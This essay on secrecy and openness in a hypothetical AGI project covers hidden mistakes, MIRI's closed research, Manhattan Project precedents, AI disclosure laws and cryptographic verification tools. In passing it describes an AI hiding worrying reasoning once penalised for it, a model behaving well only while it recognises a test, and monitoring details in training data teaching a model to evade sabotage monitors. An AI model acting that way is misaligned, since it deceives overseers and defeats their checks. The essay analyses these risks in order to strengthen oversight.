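A director who never tried to seize power could still destroy the world by wrongly believing that the AI was aligned. Secrecy gives a project more time to work on alignment, but it may also make the project worse at noticing its own mistakes. If the second effect is larger, the objection holds without any appeal to democracy, because even someone who cares only about survival should want outsiders involved.

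### How a mistake survives

Suppose the team training an AI penalises it whenever its written reasoning looks worrying. The AI stops writing down worrying thoughts, though it may still act on them. A testing team in another silo, unaware of the penalties, then reads the reasoning, finds nothing wrong and reports that the AI is safe. Both teams have done their jobs properly, but the test is now weak evidence of safety, and perhaps nobody knows enough about both teams' work to see that.

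The screening that makes staff less likely to recognise misconduct can also make them worse at checking the argument that the AI is safe. Many of them probably learned about alignment from the same few people. If they share a wrong assumption, thirty of them will be little more likely to notice it than one would be. They also have similar reasons to hope the AI is safe. In an essay for the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo suggests that the people in charge could come to trust a misaligned AI partly because they don't want to think they have been taking huge risks.

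Leaders of a secretive project also hear less dissent. A critic inside it can't take an argument to a conference and win supporters there, so the director only has to overrule one person.

Secrecy isn't the only cause of these problems. According to *"Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment" is organizationally hard*, an essay about AI companies' safety plans, most large companies probably communicate poorly between departments anyway, and people find it especially hard to notice problems that would force them to abandon a major plan. Twenty people sharing a room on a secret project might understand each other's work much better than two thousand people at an open company. Barriers between teams therefore do different damage from secrecy toward outsiders, and a project could remove those barriers while remaining secret.

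Many mistakes would come to light anyway, but Kokotajlo is most worried about those that stay hidden because the AI itself tries to stop people from noticing them. He compares AGI with SpaceX's Starship, which blew up on launch after launch even though its engineers had detailed simulations and well-understood physics. The engineers could find out what was wrong and try again. An AGI project has no comparable laws for predicting what goals an AI will learn, and it might not get a second try. It would have to find some errors by argument, which is what critics are most useful for.

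### Ten to a thousand times more thought

Kokotajlo estimates that openness would bring "10x-1000x more brainpower" to reading safety cases, searching the models for misalignment and doing alignment research. He doesn't say how he got these figures, but he wants at least ten thousand outside researchers to have access to the models, compared with the few dozen insiders in his default scenario. If "a few dozen" means 36, his range includes the resulting ratio of about 280 outsiders to each insider.

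The insiders would be working full time, though. If each outsider spent two hours of a 40-hour week on the problem, ten thousand of them would do the work of 500 full-time researchers, about 14 times as much as the insiders. Reaching the top of the range would take 36,000 people working full time. Outsiders would also learn less per hour, because Kokotajlo would let them query the models but not take the weights, and they might not see how the company had trained the models.

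The value of the extra work depends on how hard the flaw is to find. The table shows the chance that at least one reviewer finds it, assuming the reviewers work independently and each has the same small chance.

| Full-time reviewers | Each has a 1% chance | Each has a 0.01% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 36 (the insiders) | 30% | 0.4% |
| 360 (ten times as many) | 97% | 3.5% |
| 36,000 (a thousand times as many) | Almost 100% | 97% |

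Ten times as many reviewers, the bottom of Kokotajlo's range, would help enormously with the easier flaw but very little with the harder one. That increase is enough to justify a good deal of openness if the dangerous mistakes are fairly ordinary, but not if they are extremely subtle.

The assumption of independence matters even more. If there is a 20% chance that the flaw depends on something everyone in the project takes for granted, hiring more people who think the same way cannot raise the chance of finding it above 80%. One outsider with a different background might find it quickly. A project with AGI could also run thousands of copies of it to check the safety case, far outnumbering Kokotajlo's outsiders, but the copies might share a blind spot or have a reason to hide the problem.

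The insiders also have to read what the outsiders send in. If each of the ten thousand outsiders sent one report a month, each of the 36 insiders would have about 280 to read, and most of the reports would probably be wrong.

### The rare-skill reply

The criteria suggest an answer to Kokotajlo. Yudkowsky thought that very few people could find the deep flaws in an alignment plan. In 2017 he wrote that he had never seen anyone except Paul Christiano attempt what he considered deep work on the problem as a whole. If most reviewers have no chance of finding the flaw, a thousand times as many won't find it either, and their approval might make the project overconfident.

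Yudkowsky called the difficulty of recognising an alignment mindset "Graham's Design Paradox", after the essayist Paul Graham, who had pointed out that a boss with no taste can't tell which designers are good. Similarly, a project without the mindset wouldn't know which of its many critics to believe.

This is a serious reply, but if the skill is rare, the project also needs to search a larger group to find it. If one researcher in a thousand has it, a random group of 36 has a 3.5% chance of including at least one, while a group of ten thousand would include about ten. A project wouldn't choose its staff at random, but according to the paradox, it can't choose them well unless somebody there already has the skill.

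It is also often easier to recognise a flaw than to find it. If an outsider discovers an instruction that makes the AI disable its own monitoring, the staff can test the instruction without needing deep insight. The paradox applies much more strongly to a critic who says that the whole design will fail once the AI becomes smarter, because by the time anyone can test this, it may be too late.

MIRI later put more weight on having many researchers. Rob Bensinger wrote in the 2022 comments on Yudkowsky's document that nobody knew in advance which research directions would work, and that he would like to see hundreds of people try hundreds of approaches. He still thought that people with promising new ideas were rare, and that nearly everyone working on alignment full time was making unrealistically optimistic assumptions. These views are compatible, since a field can need many people to try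 different approaches and a few to judge the results.

#### Can the project judge itself?

The reply creates a worse problem for the project than for its critics. Yudkowsky says that people without the mindset tend not to realise what they are missing. A project would therefore rate itself well on alignment whether or not it had the mindset, so nobody, including the people inside, could judge from the project's confidence whether it did.

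Somebody also has to judge whether the technical lead's earlier alignment work was deep. Even if trusting Yudkowsky or Nate Soares was the best choice available in 2017, the project would depend on one or two people being right, and their colleagues could hardly overrule a lead with unlimited political capital. Secrecy would make this worse by excluding outsiders who might have noticed a mistake.

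### MIRI's closed research

MIRI tried something like this on a small scale. Soares, then its executive director, announced in *2018 update* (2018) that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning results would stay inside MIRI unless somebody decided to release them.

He had reasons beyond the fear of helping rivals. He said that researchers, including him, had been flinching away from potentially dangerous ideas because they hadn't yet worked out whether the ideas would be safe to publish. When MIRI set up closed rooms and retreats, the researchers reported that they could think more freely. It was also hard to know in advance which ideas were dangerous. Some might resemble interval arithmetic, which tracks rounding errors but doesn't make computers faster. Others might resemble probability theory, which was central to discovering the methods that recognise cats in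 photographs, even though it can't do so on its own.

Secrecy can help safety research as well as harm it. Soares admitted that under its secrecy policy MIRI would get less feedback from researchers elsewhere and would find it harder to recruit people, raise money and help others. He expected these drawbacks to be substantial, but predicted that the policy would still speed up MIRI's research significantly. In *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (Axios, 2018), Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, said the policy was useful if only because it would generate data about the consequences.

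In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the private research he had been most excited about had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep making it their main focus. The research was moving too slowly. He wasn't sure whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory, and he didn't list secrecy as a possible cause.

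This is weak evidence against closed research, because nobody ran the same programme in the open. Secrecy may have sped up a project that was always going to fail. Most of the rest of the field did publish, and by MIRI's later account it hadn't made much progress relative to what was needed either. MIRI's leaders also gave up on their favourite project after about three years, so a closed group can sometimes recognise that it is failing.

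But nobody can say whether an outside critic would have told them so in the first year. Others couldn't learn much from the failure, so another group could spend three years repeating the same mistake. *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* complains that, in some research areas, nobody really knows what MIRI tried or how it turned out.

#### A team that heard its critic too late

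Thomas Kwa gives more direct evidence in *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience*, a 2023 dialogue by Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon. In September 2022 he joined a small MIRI team that Soares mentored for about one week in six. Soares kept most of his detailed ideas from the team because he thought they were too close to ideas for making AI more powerful. The team got his approval before passing on anything he did share. Since the point of the project was to absorb his way of thinking, the members often couldn't tell which of their ideas came from his, which discouraged them from sharing anything.

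Kwa came to think they had been too cautious. When they finally discussed the project with Buck Shlegeris, another alignment researcher, he pointed out so many problems that Kwa said hearing them sooner would have made him leave earlier. Kwa suggested that such a team should work openly until it got impressive results, and then go private. This would suit a small research team better than an AGI project, which might not recognise a dangerous result until after publishing it.

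One member of the team later estimated the danger very roughly. They guessed there was a 15% chance that Soares's way of thinking would help people build stronger AI. In that case, it had a 50% chance of spreading if the team talked to lots of people, or 15% if the team was careful. Talking widely would therefore have raised the chance of harm from about 2% to 7.5%. That increase could be a good reason for silence if the harm was large, but silence also meant the team missed out on criticism.

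The secrecy rules also caused confusion. Soares said he had left decisions about sharing to the judgement of the team's leader, Vivek Hebbar, but had perhaps not made this clear to the others.

Kwa blamed secrecy less than he blamed the team's inexperience, Soares's unusual methods and the difficulty of communicating with him. Soares became visibly distressed when he thought the team had misunderstood something, so its members learned to disagree with him less. That could happen in any organisation with a respected leader, but it is more dangerous in a closed one, where people have nobody else to ask.

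#### Jessica Taylor's account

Jessica Taylor's *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021) describes her time at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, before it announced the policy. (CFAR is the Center for Applied Rationality, a closely connected organisation.) She writes that the leadership told her and other researchers not even to ask what their colleagues were working on, since somebody with a secret project might have to reveal that it existed. They were supposed to describe their work to an executive, who could connect people with similar projects.

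If she remembers this correctly, MIRI made the executive responsible for noticing every useful connection between its researchers. It could have protected its secrets with much less harm by letting people say they had a secret project without saying what it was.

Taylor also wrote that colleagues tried hard to persuade her that AGI was coming soon and that she was endangering the world by talking openly about AI, even in the abstract. She said they discouraged her from publishing a blog post about when AGI might arrive. An argument like this can make errors harder to find by making it seem dangerous to say that the leadership is wrong.

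A colleague who was at MIRI for almost the same period remembered it differently. They agreed that MIRI had started keeping some research secret and that its leaders had tried to convince people that AGI might be close, but thought the leaders sincerely believed this. The colleague didn't recall being told that they couldn't know, even broadly, what others were doing. Soares replied that Taylor was truthfully reporting what she remembered, but that she had misunderstood some of their conversations and that the colleague's version more or less matched his own memory.

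Much of the argument was about what caused the severe mental breakdown Taylor suffered in 2017 and others she described in the same community. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander blamed the influence of a social group outside MIRI. In *Occupational Infohazards*, Taylor answered that she had felt people around her were acting harmfully before she talked to the person at the centre of that group. This dispute doesn't settle how the secrecy affected MIRI's research. Her account mainly shows that former colleagues can disagree even about what the rules were, which suggests that outsiders would find it hard to judge a closed project later.

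### Compartments at Los Alamos

In the dialogue with Kwa, Bird Concept said that former MIRI employees had made complaints like those of the physicists at Los Alamos. General Groves wanted each person in the Manhattan Project to know only what their job required. Oppenheimer thought physicists couldn't solve the problem that way, so he set up a regular colloquium where scientists from different groups could hear about each other's work. Groves disliked it but accepted it, with limits on who could attend.

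The laboratory soon had to correct a large error. In 1944 Emilio Segrè's group found that plutonium made in reactors released too many stray neutrons for the gun-type bomb the laboratory was planning. Within months, Oppenheimer reorganised much of the staff around a different design, implosion. The change would probably have been harder if most of them had known nothing about implosion.

The clearest case of secrecy damaging safety comes from Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the Manhattan Project enriched its uranium. The physicist Richard Feynman later described it in a talk. The army knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed and thought the plant would never have that much in one place. It didn't know that water slows neutrons, so a much smaller amount can start a chain reaction in a solution. The radiation could have killed the people nearby. The workers carried the solution around unaware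 of the danger, because the army had deliberately not told them what it was for.

Segrè noticed the problem on a visit. Oppenheimer sent Feynman to explain the physics and told him to say that Los Alamos couldn't take responsibility for safety at the plant unless the staff there knew how the material behaved. The officers agreed, and the engineers changed the plant.

The story strongly supports the objection to silos but gives little support to publication. The plant needed only one visitor from another silo and a short physics lesson, both of which the army could keep secret from Germany and Congress.

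Openness within Los Alamos also created a security risk. Klaus Fuchs, who worked on implosion there, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945. Stricter compartments might not have prevented this, because he needed much of the information for his own work, but they would have limited what else he could learn. Yudkowsky would also point out that the world survived that leak.

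### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

A closed project can also get an important question right. In the summer of 1942 Edward Teller suggested to a small group of physicists in Berkeley that the heat of an atomic bomb might set off fusion in the air's nitrogen. If the reaction spread, it would kill everyone. Oppenheimer took this seriously enough to travel to Michigan to discuss it with Arthur Compton. Hans Bethe checked Teller's assumptions, found mistakes and concluded that the reaction wouldn't happen.

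Burning nitrogen releases energy, but hot air also loses energy as radiation. If it always loses more than it gains, the fire goes out. Teller and two colleagues set out the full argument in a secret report dated August 1946, a year after the first bomb test. Even with assumptions that favoured ignition, they found that the losses were always larger. The smallest ratio of losses to gains was about 1.6 to 1, at temperatures far beyond what the bombs of the time could produce. They still recommended further work, because the argument was complicated and lacked good experimental data.

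A handful of Manhattan Project physicists checked in secret whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere, and they correctly concluded that it would not. This supports the rare-skill reply, since Hans Bethe contributed more to the check than ten thousand ordinary reviewers would have. It also helped that the group included both Edward Teller, who raised the concern, and Bethe, who was able to refute it.

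But similar scientists working under similar secrecy got another calculation badly wrong. In 1954 American scientists tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll, in a test called Castle Bravo. They had assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would contribute almost nothing, but it contributed a great deal, and the bomb was about two and a half times as powerful as they expected. Fallout injured islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. One success and one failure aren't enough to show how often secret checks work, especially since people can only study cases in which humanity survived.

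The ignition question was also much easier than alignment. The physicists knew exactly what they were asking, they had a theory that specified which quantities to compare, and nitrogen can't detect a test and change its behavior. Kokotajlo expects an AGI project to have arguments with equally high stakes, but "with fewer calculations and more speculation". One brilliant person would have a harder time settling such an argument, and it would matter more who else takes part.

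## Ways to disclose or verify without giving the technology away

A project that wanted more people to take part in such an argument would have to show them enough to examine without letting a rival build the same AI. Some secrets are far more useful to rivals than to critics, and others are far more useful to critics, so the project can decide about each kind separately. When it can't release something, it may still be able to prove a particular fact about it.

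### What each secret is worth

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, published in 2017, when most leading developers still published much of their research, Bostrom distinguished between kinds of openness. He judged each by its effect on two problems: making advanced AI do what its designers intend, and getting the people who control it to use it for the common good.

Openness about science and source code worried him most. If every developer has the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate them, and the race gets closer. Suppose making a finished AI safe takes another six months. A project with a one-year lead could do this and stay ahead, but one with a three-month lead would be overtaken by somebody less careful. A close race also makes it hard to use a safety method that slows the AI down.

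He thought openness about safety techniques was clearly good, as long as it didn't reveal too much else. He generally welcomed openness about goals and governance too, since competitors who expect to gain from a project's success have less reason to cut corners. He was unsure about openness on capabilities, because it helps society prepare and helps governments see when to step in, but may also make rivals race harder.

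Bostrom also argued for showing outsiders the safety work in particular, because developers get plenty of objective feedback on what their AI can do but much less on whether it is safe, so they can more easily fool themselves about safety. He allowed an exception for a group that is unusually altruistic and careful, because less conscientious outsiders might dilute its efforts. An adequate project would qualify for this exception, but many inadequate projects would also believe that they qualify.

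The table applies this approach to what an AGI project's overseers would probably ask about. The ratings are rough judgements. The last column draws on Daniel Kokotajlo's essay for the AI Futures Project and Forethought's coup paper, both of which propose who should be told what.

| Information | Use to a rival | Use to an overseer | Who could have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Very high | Low, unless the overseer can test them | Nobody outside; testers query the model under supervision |
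| Training methods and code | Very high | High, especially for finding a secret loyalty | A few cleared auditors |
| Evidence of research speed | High | Very high | Cleared auditors; the public gets a headline figure |
| Capability levels | Moderate | Very high | The public, without dangerous details |
| Safety case | Low, apart from passages on design and security | Very high | The public; auditors see the full text |
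| Rules for the AI's behaviour | Very low | High | The public, with few redactions |
| Who uses the AI, for what, and with how much computing power | Moderate | Very high | Officials, legislators and auditors; the public gets a redacted version |
| Incidents | Low, once the project has fixed the flaw | High | The authorities at once, the public later |
| Who decides | Almost none | Very high | The public |

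Much of the information an overseer needs is of little use to someone trying to steal the technology. Knowing who may approve a training run doesn't help anyone carry one out, so a project can't cite closure as a reason to hide its chain of command. Publishing names would show spies who to bribe or threaten, but the project could publish the positions and the rules and give the names only to the authorities.

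### Who should be told what

Kokotajlo would start by having chief executives promise publicly not to train AGI in secret. They would say that doing so may be impossible, but that if it is possible, it would be unsafe and unethical. Anyone who thinks secrecy is impossible anyway can easily make this promise, and breaking it would be embarrassing.

He would then add reporting duties, either voluntary or legal. Once a company's models reached a certain score on agreed benchmarks, it would have to post its best internal results on every important measure of capability. This threshold would spare companies that are nowhere near AGI. But a company could avoid reporting by not running the benchmarks, so someone else would need the right to run them.

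Kokotajlo's plan would give ten thousand outside researchers access to every model the company still used internally, including those it never released. Giving so many people access is sensible only if the project could tolerate some of that access being stolen. If each researcher's login had a 0.1% chance of theft in a year, thieves would get about ten logins a year. They couldn't take the weights that way, but they could train a cheaper imitation on the model's answers. Kokotajlo wants heavy monitoring of this access, which would help, because a useful imitation probably needs far more answers than a normal researcher would request.

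Forethought has a wider list of things to disclose. It includes the AI's capabilities, the rules for its behaviour and how well it follows them, the safeguards against a coup, and the project's own estimate of how likely a coup is. It also includes a record of who uses the AI, for what, and with how much computing power.

The usage record might be the most valuable item on the list. If a project runs a million AI workers, 1% of its computing power is enough to run ten thousand of them, and an overseer who got only rounded totals could miss that many working in secret.

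Ideally, Forethought would want all of this to be public. Where that would be dangerous, it would still want the information shared with many of the project's employees, officials in the executive branch, several legislators from every major party, and expert bodies such as AI safety institutes and independent auditors. Academics, allied countries, civil society and journalists would be included where possible. The auditors would need enough access to confirm that the disclosures were accurate and the redactions justified, because legislators usually couldn't judge this themselves.

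Showing the usage record to many people makes a leak more likely, but a leaked record would do less damage than leaked code. Suppose 100 people see the record and each has a 0.1% chance of leaking it in a year. The chance of at least one leak is 9.5%. If a leaked record did a hundredth as much harm as leaked code, the expected harm would be about the same as from letting one more such person see the code.

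### Facts that help both sides

Some information, such as an AI's architecture, is very useful to both rivals and overseers. Research speed is the clearest example, since Anthropic wouldn't let METR publish most of the evidence METR found most informative in November. One compromise is to agree on a threshold in advance and publish only whether the project has crossed it. Another is to publish the evidence late. If rivals would discover a method within nine months, describing it after that gives them little. But at the doubled pace METR estimated, nine months brings as much progress as 18 months used to, and the public would be judging decisions that nobody could reverse, so somebody with the power to intervene would have to see the evidence at once.

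Facts that are harmless alone can also be revealing in combination. Suppose a project reports that its new model matches last year's on every test, and separately that training it took a quarter of the computing power. Neither report describes a method, but rivals could infer that a fourfold gain in efficiency is possible and look for it. Whoever approves disclosures therefore has to consider everything the project has already published, which tends to make them cautious.

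A safety case poses an unusual problem because the AI might read it. Developers train models on text from the internet, so a published explanation of how the project watches for sabotage could teach a later model how to avoid getting caught. The project can filter its own training data, but it would also have to remove every article that discussed the safety case. This is a good reason to keep the details of monitoring out of the public version, but not to hide the evidence that the monitoring works.

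### What the law requires in late 2026

Governments have begun to sort information in a similar way. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they test for catastrophic risks, protect unreleased weights and manage the dangers of using their models internally.

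New York's RAISE Act is similar to California's law but doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that the state rewrote the act in March to bring it closer to California's. The act gives the state's financial regulator broad power to make further rules, which California's law doesn't give its own agency.

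Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) drafted the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign up must give the AI Office a report on each of their most advanced models before placing it on the market, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The companies publish a summary only "as necessary", as LexBlog notes, and whatever the authorities obtain under *Article 55* of the Act stays confidential.

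| Law | What the public gets | What only the authorities get | Deadline for reporting incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Safety framework; a report on each released model | Summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months | 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Much the same, plus a list of registered large developers | Much the same, plus a statement of who owns the company | 72 hours |
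| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Summaries, where necessary | A full report on each model before release | 2 days for a serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach |

Both American laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Both let companies redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security. The company has to describe and justify each redaction as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years. An investigator can examine these records later, but neither law provides for routine checks of the redactions.

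California's law is weaker than its early drafts. An analysis for the California Legislature records that amendments replaced public disclosure of risk assessments for internal models with confidential summaries, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. An earlier version considered by the State Assembly would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, but the final law does not. A company must explain its approach to outside assessment and report how far outsiders were involved, but it chooses those outsiders itself.

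In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53's first year, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe the law's approach as trusting companies to manage their risks while government bodies verify their claims. So far, there is much more trust than verification. Ziosi and colleagues think California still has to strengthen verification, get enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

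#### The projects these laws miss

An operationally adequate project could legally avoid most of these duties. SB 53 requires a report on a model when the developer makes it available to a third party, so a project that used its AGI only internally would never have to write one. It would still have to give the state a framework and the confidential summaries if it had more than $500 million in revenue, but a project with no customers might have little revenue. Its main remaining duty would then be to report critical safety incidents.

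Under SB 53, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, and New York's law uses the same definition. These laws would let a project say nothing about a theft until somebody had been hurt, whereas Yudkowsky considers the theft itself the emergency.

The RAISE Act applies to developers that make their models available in New York, so it too could fail to cover an AGI used only internally. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the AI Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A separate exemption covers models developed and used solely for scientific research, according to the text in the Emerging Technology Observatory's collection. A project that used its AGI to design a better AGI could argue that it was still doing research.

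Government projects can avoid disclosure even more easily, because SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body. A federal agency that wanted secrecy could therefore require it in the contract.

Congress may also override the states, though it hadn't by 29 November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The pending FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. One of its sponsors has since proposed letting states keep laws that are more protective than the federal one. If that version passed, states themselves could still close the gap for internal models.

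### Checking a claim about something hidden

All of these reports share a weakness, which is that the project writes them. An overseer who reads that a model passed a test has to either trust the project or see the model. To avoid this choice, cryptographers and arms control experts have worked on ways for one party to prove a fact about something without showing the thing itself to the other.

#### A fingerprint of the weights

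A digital fingerprint, or hash, is a short number that a computer calculates from a file. A common standard called SHA-256 produces a fingerprint of 256 binary digits, however large the file is. Changing a single weight in a model's file gives a completely different fingerprint. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same fingerprint, or to recover a model's weights from its fingerprint.

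A project that followed Forethought's advice about fingerprints could give copies of its model's fingerprint to a court, a legislative committee and a foreign government. If investigators later calculated the fingerprint of the stored model and got the same number, they would know that nobody had altered the file. A director who wanted to conceal a change would have to corrupt every holder of the number. The holders wouldn't learn anything from it that helped them build the AI.

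Programmers use this method every day to check software, and it takes little computation. It works only if the project fingerprinted the right file at the right time. A secret loyalty planted during training would already be in the file and would pass every later check. Legitimate updates also change the fingerprint, so a project that retrained its model weekly would have to lodge 52 fingerprints a year and explain each change. A fingerprint also identifies only a file in storage, and the project may be running a different one.

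Fingerprints may be more useful for records than for weights. A project could lodge a fingerprint of its minutes, orders and test results every evening without revealing any of them. For short documents, it would add random text first, so that nobody could guess the contents and confirm the guess. Years later, a court could check whether the minutes were the originals. The project could still destroy them, as officials did in the Iran-Contra affair, but it couldn't rewrite them undetected. It would also have to explain why a document with a lodged fingerprint had disappeared.

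#### A test inside sealed hardware

Some processors can run a program in a protected area that even the computer's owner isn't supposed to be able to read. The chip encrypts the data in its memory and can issue a certificate stating which program it ran, signed with a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip.

A project and an overseer could use such a machine to test a model that the overseer may not see, with questions that the project may not see:

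1. They agree on a testing program, and both inspect it for tricks.
2. The project loads its encrypted weights and the overseer loads encrypted questions.
3. The machine calculates the fingerprint of the weights, runs the test and deletes everything except the score.
4. It issues a signed certificate with the score and the fingerprints of the weights, the program and the questions.

The overseer then knows what the model with that fingerprint scored on the test. The project couldn't have trained the model on the questions, and the overseer couldn't have copied the weights.

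Nvidia's main AI chips have offered this kind of protection since 2023. In 2025 Christoph Schnabl and colleagues at the University of Cambridge built a small-scale prototype that ran standard tests on Llama, Meta's openly available model, inside a protected area and certified the results.

The main assumption is that nobody can get the secret key out of the chip. In October 2025 a group of American researchers showed that somebody with physical access to a server could do this with equipment costing less than $1,000. Their attack, TEE.fail, recorded the traffic between the processor and its memory, which let them forge certificates for Intel's protected systems, steal secret keys that programs were using inside AMD's, and undermine Nvidia's protection. Most cloud customers can accept this risk because their data is in a guarded building that belongs to somebody else. But an AGI project would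 own the building and be the party under inspection, so the overseer would have to supply the machine, guard it with seals and cameras, or put it in a place that neither side controls alone.

Even a perfectly secure machine would give only the result of one test. A model that recognised the test could behave well until it ended. The certificate also wouldn't cover a second model that the project didn't bring.

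#### Keys held by several people

A project can encrypt its weights and divide the key among several people, so that nobody can move or copy them alone. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979. To let any two of three people recover a secret number, the project picks a straight line that crosses the vertical axis of a graph at that number, and gives each person a different point on the line. Any two of them can draw the line and read off the number. One person alone can't tell where the line crosses the axis, because lines with every possible slope pass through a single point. For larger groups, the method can use curves instead of straight lines.

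Suppose that any three of five keyholders can unlock the weights, and that a thief has a 5% chance of corrupting each of them, independently. The thief's chance of corrupting enough keyholders is then about 0.12%, compared with 5% if a single keyholder could unlock the weights. But the project could also lock itself out. If each keyholder independently has a 10% chance of being unreachable in an emergency, there is a 0.9% chance that too few can be reached to unlock the weights.

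This method is mature too. The organisation that manages internet names requires several independent officers to be present before anyone can use its master key. In 2025 Anthropic announced that access to its model weights required authorisation from two people. Both could be its own employees, so the rule guards against a rogue engineer much better than against misuse by the company itself. A project that wanted to guard against its own director would give some of the keys to outsiders.

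The keys show that enough people approved a request, but not that the request was honest. A keyholder who doesn't understand the request adds delay without checking it. The method also assumes that no unencrypted copy exists. A computer has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so whoever controls that computer may be able to copy them without anyone's approval. Divided keys therefore work best with protected hardware, but they are still vulnerable if the owner of the building attacks that hardware.

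#### Proof without disclosure

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the idea in theoretical computer science in 1985. In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston adapted it to a physical problem much like the one an AGI project faces.

Countries that agree to dismantle nuclear warheads need to know that the objects they destroy are real warheads. But an inspector who measured a warhead properly would learn how to build it. One solution is to compare each object with a warhead the inspector already trusts, perhaps one picked at random from a deployed missile, without recording an image of either.

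A beam of neutrons passes through the object to a set of detectors. Suppose a genuine warhead lets 3,200 neutrons through to one detector. The host country secretly loads that detector with 1,800 counts beforehand, so that it ends up reading about 5,000. The host does the same for every other detector, using a different secret number for each. If the object is genuine, all the detectors read about 5,000 and the inspector sees a uniform image. If a fake lets 3,500 neutrons through to the first detector, it reads about 5,300. Random variation in such a count is only about 70 either way, so the difference is easy to detect.

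The host might try to cheat by loading the detectors to suit the fake. To prevent this, the host has to prepare two sets of detectors, and the inspector chooses which set to use on the trusted warhead and which on the object under test. If the sets differ, the inspector has at least a 50% chance of noticing in each round, so a cheating host has less than a one in a thousand chance of getting through ten rounds undetected.

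In 2016 some of the same researchers and colleagues demonstrated the method with a real neutron beam, using small cubes of steel and aluminium in place of a warhead. The method is still used only in the laboratory because no treaty has yet required inspectors to use it.

An AI project can do the equivalent with a mathematical proof. It first publishes a commitment to its weights, which works like a fingerprint. It then runs the model and proves that the committed weights produce a certain answer or test score. The overseer can check the proof quickly on an ordinary computer, and learns nothing else about the weights. Unlike the sealed test, this doesn't require trusting anyone's hardware, so the project could own the building and all the machines in it.

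A proof still takes far more computing than the calculation it is about. In 2024 Haochen Sun and colleagues proved a single run of a language model with 13 billion weights in just under 15 minutes. At that speed, a test with 10,000 questions would take one machine about 104 days, and the leading models are much larger. Proving that a project trained a model in a particular way is harder. Another group that year needed about 15 minutes for each step of training a network with ten million weights, and a large training run has a great many steps. Better methods and more machines will bring these times down. By 2026 it was reasonable to ask for proofs about small models or a few important answers from a large one, but not for a proof of a whole training run at the frontier.

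These proofs also assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard for anyone to solve. That is normally a safe assumption, but here the party with a motive to cheat has an AGI, which might find a weakness that no outside cryptographer knows about.

A more basic limit is that only exact statements can be proved. A computer can prove that a model gave particular answers to particular questions, since that is a statement about arithmetic, but it can't prove that the model is aligned, because nobody has defined alignment in terms of weights. The warhead inspectors avoided a similar problem by comparing each object with a trusted example. An AGI project's overseers could prove that the model in use is the one auditors examined, but they have no AGI that everybody already trusts to compare it with.

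### Choosing the question

All four methods help an overseer who already knows what to ask. An overseer could hold a valid certificate for one model while the director used another in a different building. To rule that out, inspectors would have to account for all of the project's computing power. They could do some of this without learning technical secrets, for example by comparing a site's electricity use with the work the project had declared. This would reveal a large hidden training run much more easily than a few hours of unauthorized use on machines approved for other work.

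The overseer can also make the project commit to its training records before it knows which ones will be inspected. The project would submit cryptographic fingerprints of all the records, and the overseer would then choose some at random to inspect. If 1% of the records were false, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them 95% of the time. But if someone had altered a single record out of a million, a sample of that size would include it only 0.03% of the time. To find a small, deliberate change, the overseer needs a tip from somebody who knows where to look.

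Someone must also decide what happens after a bad result. Even if a certificate shows beyond reasonable doubt that a model failed a safety test, the project can keep using the model. Outside keyholders have slightly more influence, because they can refuse to unlock the weights until the model passes. That works only if the project has agreed, or is legally required, to give them keys that it can't bypass. They also have to refuse before the weights are unlocked, since a project that is already running the AI may not need their approval again to keep it running.
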